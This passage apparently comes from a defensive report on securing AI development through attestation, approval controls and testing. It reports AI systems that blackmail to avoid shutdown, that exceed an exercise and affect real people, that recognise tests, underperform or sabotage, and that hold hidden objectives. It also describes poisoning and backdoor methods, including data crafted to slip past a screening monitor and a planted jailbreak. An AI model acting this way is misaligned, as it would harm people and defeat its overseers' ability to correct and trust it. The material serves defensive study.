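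Three powers lie behind a reference value, and they are easiest to see side by side:

| Power | What the holder can do | What an agent could do with this power alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a change | Write code, data or settings and submit them for approval | Submit something harmful, which still has to get past a reviewer |
| Approving a change | Sign a release or add its hash to the reference values | Approve a harmful change that somebody else proposed |
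| Operating the verifier | Hold the list, compare reports with it, and decide what happens after a mismatch | Ignore a mismatch, or accept a hash that nobody approved |

Agents at AI companies routinely propose changes as part of their work. The danger grows when such an agent also holds one of the other powers. Irregular's agent could both retrain the shared model and deploy it, so nobody else had to approve the change.

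An organisation can also unintentionally give people the power to approve. People review source code, but machines run the program that a build system compiles from it, and the reference value is the hash of that compiled program. Anyone who controls the build system can therefore influence what gets approved, even if no policy lists them as an approver.

### Valid signatures on bad software

This happened to SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages computer networks. Attackers got into its build system and added a backdoor while the system was compiling Orion. SolarWinds signed the finished product as usual and began shipping it in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

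The source code that people had approved in SolarWinds' repository stayed clean, but the compiled program did not match it, so reviewing the source more carefully would not have helped. Attestation would not have helped either, because SolarWinds would have calculated the reference value from that compiled program. SolarWinds afterwards began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

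The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 came from an authorised maintainer. XZ Utils is a free compression program that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that affected remote logins on some Linux systems. The signatures were valid because Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases.

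Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but, luckily, hardly any stable systems. Jia Tan had built up a good record, so the case is worrying for anyone who plans to give agents wider permissions on the same basis.

PKfail, also from 2024, was a problem with secure boot's master key, called the platform key. Whoever holds the private half of this key can change which signers a machine accepts. The firmware supplier AMI gave computer makers a sample key for testing, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which they were supposed to replace. The security company Binarly found that hundreds of models from manufacturers including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro had shipped with test keys. The private half of one of these keys had leaked onto a public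 website.

An attacker with administrator rights on an affected machine could use the leaked test key to make secure boot accept malicious software. Makers fixed this with a firmware update containing a proper key, but only for machines they still supported. Measured boot would have helped a little, because it records the list of accepted signers, so adding one would change the measurement. But an operator who took the reference value from a brand-new machine would have approved the test key too.

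### When agents write most of the code

Agents now propose most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Google's engineers still have to approve that code.

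Such figures deserve some caution. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier prediction of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had probably not come true, although he said it had. It also warned against using the share of code to measure how much faster engineers work. Lines of code are still reasonable to count when considering approvals, because somebody is supposed to read them.

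Reviewers have much more code to read. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent as many hours on review as in 2024, each line would get an eighth of the review time.

Other companies have the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. They conclude that review had become a bottleneck. The additional comments and revisions suggest that reviewers were still raising objections, which is better than approving everything, but the bottleneck also gives companies a strong incentive to automate review.

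*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones, and 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing such code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the results.

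HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that the product's team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

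Automated reviewers may well catch more ordinary bugs than tired people do, but they are less reassuring as a defence against the model itself. If nobody understands the whole program, a human signature shows only that a person agreed to the release. That is weaker than knowing approval, which separates an authorised change from tampering.

### Two-person approval

An organisation can require two people to agree before a change takes effect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, requires this for critical operations on protected models. At least one person must be a custodian with the highest clearance, which involves background checks and interviews, so an agent could hardly qualify. The standard calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key so that neither person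 can use it alone.

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each new model before deployment, and somebody independent to check that the deployed weights match the authorised checkpoint. They want the same rule for changes to training datasets and to the programs that filter out poisoned data. An agent could otherwise alter either of these well before anybody approves a model.

The benefit depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If one reviewer misses a flaw with probability p and another with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then

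chance that both miss it = p × q

If two reviewers each miss a fifth of flaws, and their misses are independent, 4% of flaws get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the figure could be close to 20%, and the second review would add little. A person who approves whatever the automated reviewer recommends adds just as little.

Both approvers may also be misled about what they are approving. In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion even though several people had to approve the transfer with keys held in separate hardware devices. The attackers had tampered with the web page that showed the approvers what they were signing. Nobody can recognise a release by its hash, so approvers depend on software to show which release it belongs to. The agent must be unable to tamper with that software as well.

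Senior managers are another weak point. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. If one person can waive the two-person rule in an emergency, an agent only has to convince that person there is one.

### Signing keys in hardware modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that holds private keys and signs data without ever releasing the keys. An HSM would have prevented the leak behind PKfail if AMI's customers had created their own keys in one.

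A hardware security module (HSM) signs whatever an authorised program sends it. The SolarWinds attackers didn't need to steal a signing key, because the company's normal process signed the altered product for them. If an agent can submit releases to the signing service, keeping the key in hardware only stops it from signing after it loses that access. An HSM is much more useful when it also enforces the two-person rule by signing only after both approvers have authenticated to it.

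Organisations also need separate keys for testing and production, and a plan for replacing a stolen one. Revoking a key can invalidate every good release it signed, unless a trusted record shows which signatures came before the theft. The key that signs the list of reference values is easier to overlook than the one that signs releases, but it needs at least as much protection.

### Reproducible builds

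A build is reproducible if compiling the same source code with the same tools and instructions always produces exactly the same file. Several parties can then compile the program independently and compare hashes, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for enclave programs.

Independent rebuilding addresses the SolarWinds problem directly, because a build from the clean source would not have matched the signed product. It would have worked less well for XZ Utils. The component needed to activate that backdoor was in Jia Tan's release archives but not in the public source repository. Linux distributions that compiled from the archive would all have got the same backdoored result. Builders therefore have to start from the source that people reviewed.

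Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, publishes its source code on GitHub, where an automated service compiles it and signs a public record of the source version and tools used. Tinfoil was still working on reproducible builds at the time, so customers had to trust the compilation step.

For AI, the method's main limitation is that it covers programs but not weights. Independent parties can rebuild the serving program or the training code, but repeating a large training run to check its weights isn't practical.

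### Public transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of releases. Its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter any without detection. The entries are usually stored in a Merkle tree. The operator signs the tree's root hash from time to time, and each signed root is called a checkpoint. A short chain of hashes proves that a particular release is in the tree, and another short proof shows that a newer checkpoint still contains everything in an older one.

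If the verifier accepts only hashes that appear in the log, nobody can secretly add a reference value for one machine and delete it the next day. An agent that can approve releases could still approve a harmful one, but the approval would remain permanently in the public log.

A dishonest log operator could show one list to the verifier and another to everyone else. Independent parties called witnesses guard against this by checking that the log only grows and cosigning its checkpoints. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* notes that misuse of a witness's key is much harder to detect, because witnesses don't keep a history of what they have signed. One project therefore runs witnesses on custom hardware, and enclaves could provide similar protection in the cloud.

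Somebody also has to read the log, because an unexpected entry that nobody notices won't stop the release, though it is useful evidence later. AI companies may also be reluctant to publish a log of their internal releases. A hash reveals almost nothing about a model, but competitors could learn something from the timing and number of entries. A company could keep the log private and have outside witnesses sign its checkpoints, which would still stop anyone from rewriting it.

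### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the log controls which servers receive users' data:

1. Apple records the measurements of all code that runs on the servers in a public append-only log.
2. A server attests to the software it is running.
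3. The user's device compares the server's measurements with the log.
4. If they match a listed release, the device encrypts the request so that this server can read it. Otherwise, it sends the server nothing.

The verifier here is the customer's phone, which is about as independent of the server administrators as a verifier can be. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, so administrators can't log in and change a running server. This solves much of the problem of an agent inside the enclave, which ordinary confidential virtual machines leave unsolved.

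Apple publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them, but it gives itself up to 90 days after the log entry to do so. A device checks that a release is in the log, but not whether anyone outside Apple has inspected it. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before researchers could find it.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every machine in that fleet, which should make it much harder to pass off an outside machine as one of Apple's. For components that could expose users' data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a single stolen key of the kind TEE.fail extracted would not be enough to forge an attestation. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential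 AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software underneath the virtual machines for outsiders to inspect.

Apple designed this system to protect privacy, and it alone still decides which software its devices trust. An agent that gained Apple's power to approve releases could get a harmful one accepted. But it would have to release it publicly and across the whole service, and a copy would be due to researchers within three months. Few other operators of AI models accept that much public scrutiny.

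### A verifier that somebody else runs

Separating the verifier from the people who build and approve software takes comparatively little work. A different team can run it on machines where the development agents have no accounts, with separate administrators and a separate copy of the reference values. The separation fails if both teams use the same login system and an agent administers it, because that agent could give itself access to the verifier.

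An outside body would also provide some protection against the company's own executives. But if the developer just sends it a list of hashes to use as reference values, it can confirm only that the developer's servers match the developer's own list. To do better, it would have to build the programs itself, examine the evidence behind each approval, or at least require a reason for each new entry.

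So far, outside checking has consisted mostly of occasional audits. When Google launched Private AI Compute, its counterpart to Apple's service, it had an external auditor validate the design, and it plans to add mechanisms for deeper independent verification. An audit of a design can find serious mistakes, but it can't show what the servers are running six months later. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among AI security priorities.

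### What the security frameworks ask for

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviews with 32 experts, is the usual reference point for security at AI companies. It defines five cumulative levels. Security Level 2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The higher levels add these protections, among others:

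| Level | Measures that bear on insiders and approvals |
|---|---|
| 3 | Multi-party authorisation for sensitive operations on weights; an insider threat programme; frequent comparison of systems with an approved "gold image" |
| 4 | Monitoring logs protected in hardware; confidential computing; occasional tests of employees' integrity; stricter rules on how suppliers build software |
| 5 | Supervised physical access for everyone; a completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers of security |

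The gold image is a reference value. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unfeasible. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5.

RAND wrote these levels to prevent theft and explicitly left the protection of a model's integrity to others. Several of the measures also help protect integrity, but others, such as limits on how fast data can leave a building, do nothing against an agent that changes weights in place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research know-how, again to prevent disclosure. Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity has no equivalent set of levels.

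Thiergart and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They include integrity among their aims and consider an AI company close to fully automated research. Their standard keeps weights in isolated enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and it bans interactive programming there. Experiments designed by AI models run on confined machines elsewhere, so an agent could propose almost anything but run very little of it near the weights. The standard also requires attestation to be checked continuously, with logs that reveal tampering.

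The draft calls misaligned AI models a distinct form of insider threat but says this version contains no measures specific to them. It argues that defences against hostile states largely overlap with those needed against misaligned models. That seems right for access controls but less convincing for personnel security, a large part of the standard, since nobody can vet a model as they would an employee.

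### Trusting trust

All these safeguards depend on people being able to find a harmful change if they look hard enough at the source code. In the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that this can fail, and concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Thompson described a compiler that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. The compiler also recognised its own source code, and inserted both behaviours into every new version of itself. The source code of both programs could then be completely clean while the backdoor remained.

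Attestation would accept the result without complaint. Independent builders would get matching hashes as well, if they all used descendants of the same compiler.

David A. Wheeler later developed a check called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that S is the compiler's source code, A is the suspect compiler, which should be what S produces when it compiles itself, and T is an unrelated compiler:

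1. Compile S with T. The result, X, differs from A byte for byte, because T generates code in its own way, but it should behave the same.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. The result is Y.
3. Compare Y with A. If the build is reproducible and nobody has interfered with A, they are identical.

To survive this test, the same trick would have to be present in T, which is unlikely if unrelated people wrote it.

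Monperrus's *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* applies Thompson's question to coding agents. Claude Code wrote a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then successfully wrote itself again from the same specification. Monperrus asks what people should trust in such a chain: the specification, the model's weights, the first agent, or the environment it runs in.

Wheeler's check is harder to apply to agents because it compares every byte, while Monperrus counts two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests. Two correct agents can have different code, so a difference between them isn't evidence of tampering, and the tests would miss any hidden behaviour they don't trigger.

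Training data offers a closer parallel to Thompson's compiler. Banerjee and Aarne discuss subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model by training on data it generated, even though the data has nothing to do with that trait. A person reading the data would find nothing wrong with it, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting an attack that uses this effect. Both models must come from the same base model, so the main concern is a model that a company trains further on its own output or that of a closely related model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each piece of training data, and suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and have the models check each other's work. An unrelated model would serve roughly the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler, though the final comparison would be much less exact.

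### A harmful change that was approved

Once someone approves a harmful version, its hash becomes the reference value, so every machine running that version passes attestation, however good the hardware is. A machine still running the harmless old version may fail. This is true whether the approver was careless, overworked, deceived or complicit.

Attestation records are still useful after a bad release has been approved. When the security company FireEye found the Orion backdoor in December 2020, SolarWinds could tell customers which versions contained it, and customers could check which version they had installed. An AI company with attestation reports for its whole fleet could work out which servers had loaded a bad release and when. With a chain of reports from training, it could also find which later models descended from that release. It can then add the release's hash to a list of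 forbidden values so that attestation checks reject it in future.

Investigators can't work out what went wrong from hashes alone. The company has to keep the hashed files and a record of who approved the release, how it was tested and how people expected the model to behave, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. It should also keep the proposal and any automated review. If an agent described a change to its training data as routine cleaning, that description may be the only evidence of whether the agent deceived the reviewer or the reviewer made an honest mistake, so the agent must not be able to edit it afterwards.

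## Attested code and attested behaviour

Suppose that nobody has stolen a signing key, the approvers were honest and careful, and every hash matches. It is then tempting to argue like this:

1. The attestation report is genuine.
2. It shows that approved code ran on approved data and produced these weights.
3. Approved code and approved data produce a model that behaves acceptably.
4. So this model behaves acceptably.

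The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. Signatures, certificates and nonces support the claim that the report is genuine. A PAL\*M-style report supports the claim about code, data and weights, at least for a run on one server. Neither kind of evidence bears on whether approved code and data lead to acceptable behaviour. That claim is about what training does to a model, and it needs other support.

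### Approving a training run isn't approving a behaviour

For ordinary software, inferring acceptable behaviour from approved code is risky but reasonable, because a careful reviewer can work out what the programmer's instructions do. Training code only specifies how to adjust the weights after each batch, so the same script can produce a polite assistant or a malicious one, depending on the data. Banerjee and Aarne add that security tools can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

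Unwanted behaviour can also arise without an attacker. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier research in which models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for such problems during training. The assessment found several, including this one, and nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with the training run.

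Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more recent case. UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, a check of the model's weights against Anthropic's own reference values would have passed before, during and after the incident.

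Even someone who knows exactly what is in a dataset may not foresee its effect. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) later reported the effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning. A reviewer who approved the insecure code for some legitimate purpose would have expected the model to write insecure code, but probably not to give malicious answers on other subjects.

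### Attesting properties instead of hashes

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, objected that a hash identifies which program is running but not what the program does, and that every patch changes the hash. They proposed running programs on a trusted language runtime, similar to the Java virtual machine. The runtime could examine a program and attest to specific properties of its behaviour.

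Sadeghi and Stüble (2004) made a related proposal in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. Under their scheme, a trusted third party certifies which configurations have some property that the verifier cares about. The machine then proves that it has one of those configurations, so the verifier doesn't need to know which one. Sadeghi and Stüble worried, among other things, that companies would use hashes to shut out customers who ran a rival's operating system.

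Chantasantitam and colleagues apply the idea to AI. In their account, a trusted authority supplies the reference values that correspond to a property, and every property has a measurer, which is the part of the system that measures the relevant inputs and outputs. The choice of measurer determines what anyone can attest:

| Property | Measurer |
|---|---|
| These weights came from this code and this dataset | Hashes taken during the run |
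| A given share of the dataset's records have a certain label | A program that counts them |
| The model got a certain score on this test | A program that runs the test |
| The model has no backdoor | None known for large models |

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To establish that a model has none, a measurer would have to rule out every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 sequences of ten tokens, which is far too many to test. The alternative is to inspect the weights, but nobody knows how to work out from billions of numbers what a model will do in every situation.

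An authority could still sign a certificate stating that a model has no backdoor. Attestation could then prove that a server was running the model named in the certificate, but the certificate would be only as reliable as the authority's reasons for signing it.

### How little poison a dataset needs

Approved data is a weaker guide to behaviour because a few bad documents in a huge dataset can do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, much of it from the public web. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

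A backdoor failed to form with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-weight model. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

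Spot checks are very unlikely to catch this poisoning. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the ordinary ones were about as long, the largest models' dataset had roughly 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to implant, though, and more complex behaviour might need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, one of the backdoors gradually weakened.

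Researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic have since tested whether a backdoor survives later training, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?", 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands. The backdoor survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was present, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of tests, and it never did so on ordinary requests.

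Each of those tests allowed 32 attempts and counted as a success if any of them worked, so the success rate for a single attempt could be much lower. Poisoning 0.1% of the data also takes far more than 250 documents. Together, the two studies show that a tiny amount of poisoned data can create a backdoor and that a larger amount can create one that lasts. It is still unknown whether a tiny amount can create a lasting backdoor.

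Training data has been poisoned at least once outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety guardrails, and Pliny needed no access to DeepSeek's machines to plant it. If DeepSeek had hashed its dataset after collecting it and attested the whole training run, every measurement would have matched.

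### Data written to pass a screen

Instead of relying on people to read samples, developers can have an AI model screen all of the data for anything concerning, and approve only what passes. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a screen works against an AI model that is trying to evade it. They asked Claude for training data that would cause misalignment in a small research model and also get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production.

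Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The resulting data looked harmless to the monitor but still taught the research model to misbehave.

The game deliberately favoured Claude. Claude could practise against the monitor, the monitor is only one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. An agent that got a single attempt at an unfamiliar monitor would presumably do worse. So the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's real training data is easy to poison, but it does show that data can pass screening and still cause misalignment. Approved data therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. The result is also a good reason to limit how often agents that write training data can query the screening model.

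### Clean data that brings out the poison

A more cautious developer could train a small model on each new dataset and approve the dataset if the model behaves normally. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can fail, because poisoned data that has no effect on its own can produce a backdoor when combined with clean data.

In one experiment, they instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael,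 and never when it didn't.

More training doesn't explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 examples alone for just as many steps, and the model still produced no German. The effect isn't limited to number lists, in which the trait is invisible. In another experiment, they trained models to name birds, using obsolete nineteenth-century names when the user was Michael. On questions unrelated to birds, 8.1% of answers to Michael were in the voice of a nineteenth-century person. Adding clean examples with bird names still in use raised that share to 71.9%.

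The experiment closest to real safety work involved reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Some developers train on such examples together with an instruction that openly asks for the behaviour. This is called inoculation prompting, and the hope is that the model will behave well when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues measured how often the trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions:

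| Training data | With the inoculation prompt | With a normal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% | Not the focus of the comparison |
| One-fifth poisoned, four-fifths clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model's rate was 4.3% under the inoculation prompt. A tester who used only the normal prompt would have seen almost nothing wrong with the model trained on the mixture.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. Every poisoned example combines a task, such as continuing a list, with a trigger, such as the name Michael. Training can't tell which of them goes with the unwanted trait, and by default it links the trait to the task. The trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for lists. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so training links the trait to the trigger instead. In their model, the share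 of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. These values are close to the 0% and 72% they observed, but they chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the match is not independent evidence. The formula also doesn't explain why, in one of their models, a very large amount of poison worked without any clean data.

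These were small models, fine-tuned on data the researchers had constructed, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining or in a frontier model. The result still matters for how an organisation approves data, because a dataset's effect may depend on what else goes into the run, even though its hash stays the same. Two reviewers could each approve a dataset on sound evidence, and the datasets together could still produce a backdoor that neither would have produced alone. The organisation therefore has to approve the whole mixture and test the resulting model.

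### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Better tests will find more backdoors, but there are mathematical limits on what any test can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two such limits in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In both, the attacker controls how the model is trained. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

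The more general result applies to testers who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. A dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) such that these testers can't feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. With a secret key, the trainer can slightly alter any input to get the answer they want. The proof requires only that secure digital signatures exist. Attestation also relies on such signatures, so anyone who trusts an attestation report has little reason to reject that assumption.

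A tester who can read the weights might still notice something odd. The other result covers this case, but only for models much simpler than today's. For a training method called random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the full model and its training data. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard for computers to solve, which most cryptographers believe. They gave a similar construction for a small neural network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

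Nobody has proved this for the kind of network behind modern language models. The theorems don't imply that backdoors from ordinary data poisoning are undetectable, since someone who poisons a public dataset has much less control than a dishonest trainer. But the theorems do rule out a general-purpose test that can confirm a model has no backdoor only by querying it.

Attestation can help block one kind of backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model could find. In the random Fourier features construction, the trainer uses the normal data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the method starts from. A report that covered only the code and data could still match the expected values. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together. An attested run could then include the random seed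 among its measured inputs.

### Tying test results to exact weights

The best reply to all this is that nobody has to infer a model's behaviour from its training. A developer can test the finished model and use attestation to prove which weights took the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for doing this when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

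1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test questions and the program that scores them. Each checks the enclave's attestation report before sending anything.
2. The enclave runs the test. It hashes the weights, the program and the questions, and signs those hashes together with the result.
3. The signed result goes into a public transparency log.
4. When a user later wants to use the model, an enclave loads the weights, compares their hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ.
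5. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that ties together the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

The developer can't get a careful model tested and then quietly serve a different one. It also can't train on the test questions beforehand, because it never sees them. The system also prevents honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. In Irregular's demonstration, an agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Under this system, the retrained model would have had a new hash and no test result, so the enclave would not have served it.

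Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The enclaves had only CPUs, so the prototype ran at under 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, the same amount of text cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. (The summary's figure of 21.7 is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave.) They expected a version on confidential GPUs to bring the overhead down to as little as five times, and later measurements on Blackwell GPUs suggest that it could be much lower still, so cost isn't a lasting objection.

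The prototype tested a quantised model because memory was limited. The protocol lets a developer prove that the quantised model came from the full model, then offer users the full model on the basis of the quantised model's result. This weakens the link between the test and the model that people use, because the two models don't behave identically. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, and the full model scored 58.9%. For a safety test, it would be better to require that users get exactly the weights that the auditor tested.

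### What an honest score can hide

Even then, the signed result shows only how these weights answered these questions. Backdoors are designed to pass tests that don't contain their trigger. The agent with the surviving pretraining backdoor never misfired on ordinary requests, so such a test would have given it a clean score. The score would have been accurate and properly signed, but users who relied on it would have been worse off than if they had been suspicious.

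Models with the same score can also have quite different problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models after fine-tuning on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Some of the resulting models scored the same on the test that most researchers use, but misbehaved in different ways. A buyer couldn't tell from an attested score on that test which kind of misbehaviour to expect.

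Some models also behave differently because they recognise a test. All four Claude models in UK AISI's sabotage study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Schnabl and colleagues themselves mention models that underperform on purpose during evaluations. An enclave guarantees that the tested model is the one users will get, but not that it will behave the same way with users as it did in the test.

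Testing is still useful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either harmless model. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to detect.

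In a harder exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what it was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Attested training records would help in such an investigation because they let auditors confirm that they are searching the data the model was trained on, and not a copy that the developer has cleaned up.

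Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about what they call secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations and could conceal this from testers. It wouldn't need a trigger, which an auditor might at least find by chance. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models weren't yet capable enough for this but might soon be.

### Unwanted behaviour learned in an approved run

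Attestation can't reveal this, even with stronger hardware, because there is no mismatch to detect. The new weights came from the code, data and settings that people approved.

Tampering can be hard to distinguish from a harmful change that somebody approved, because both could produce exactly the same weights. For example, an agent could write poisoned examples knowing what they will do, and deceive a reviewer into accepting them. If the same examples came from a careless contractor or the public web, the model may have learned the behaviour without anyone inside the organisation intending it.

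An organisation can control when a new model's hash becomes a reference value. If its systems add the hash automatically whenever a run finishes with matching inputs, it is assuming that approved inputs lead to acceptable behaviour. It is safer to approve the finished weights separately, adding the hash only after people have tested those exact weights with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data. Approval then reflects a judgement about the model's behaviour. That judgement may be wrong, so the organisation also needs to be able to withdraw approval if a later test finds a problem.

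The operator should also watch what the model does in use. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control, under which the operator accepts that it may never be certain of a model's integrity and monitors the model to block harmful actions as they happen. If the monitor catches something, a complete record of the training inputs lets investigators repeat the fine-tuning with parts of the data left out. Given Clarke and colleagues' results, they would have to try leaving out the clean data as well.
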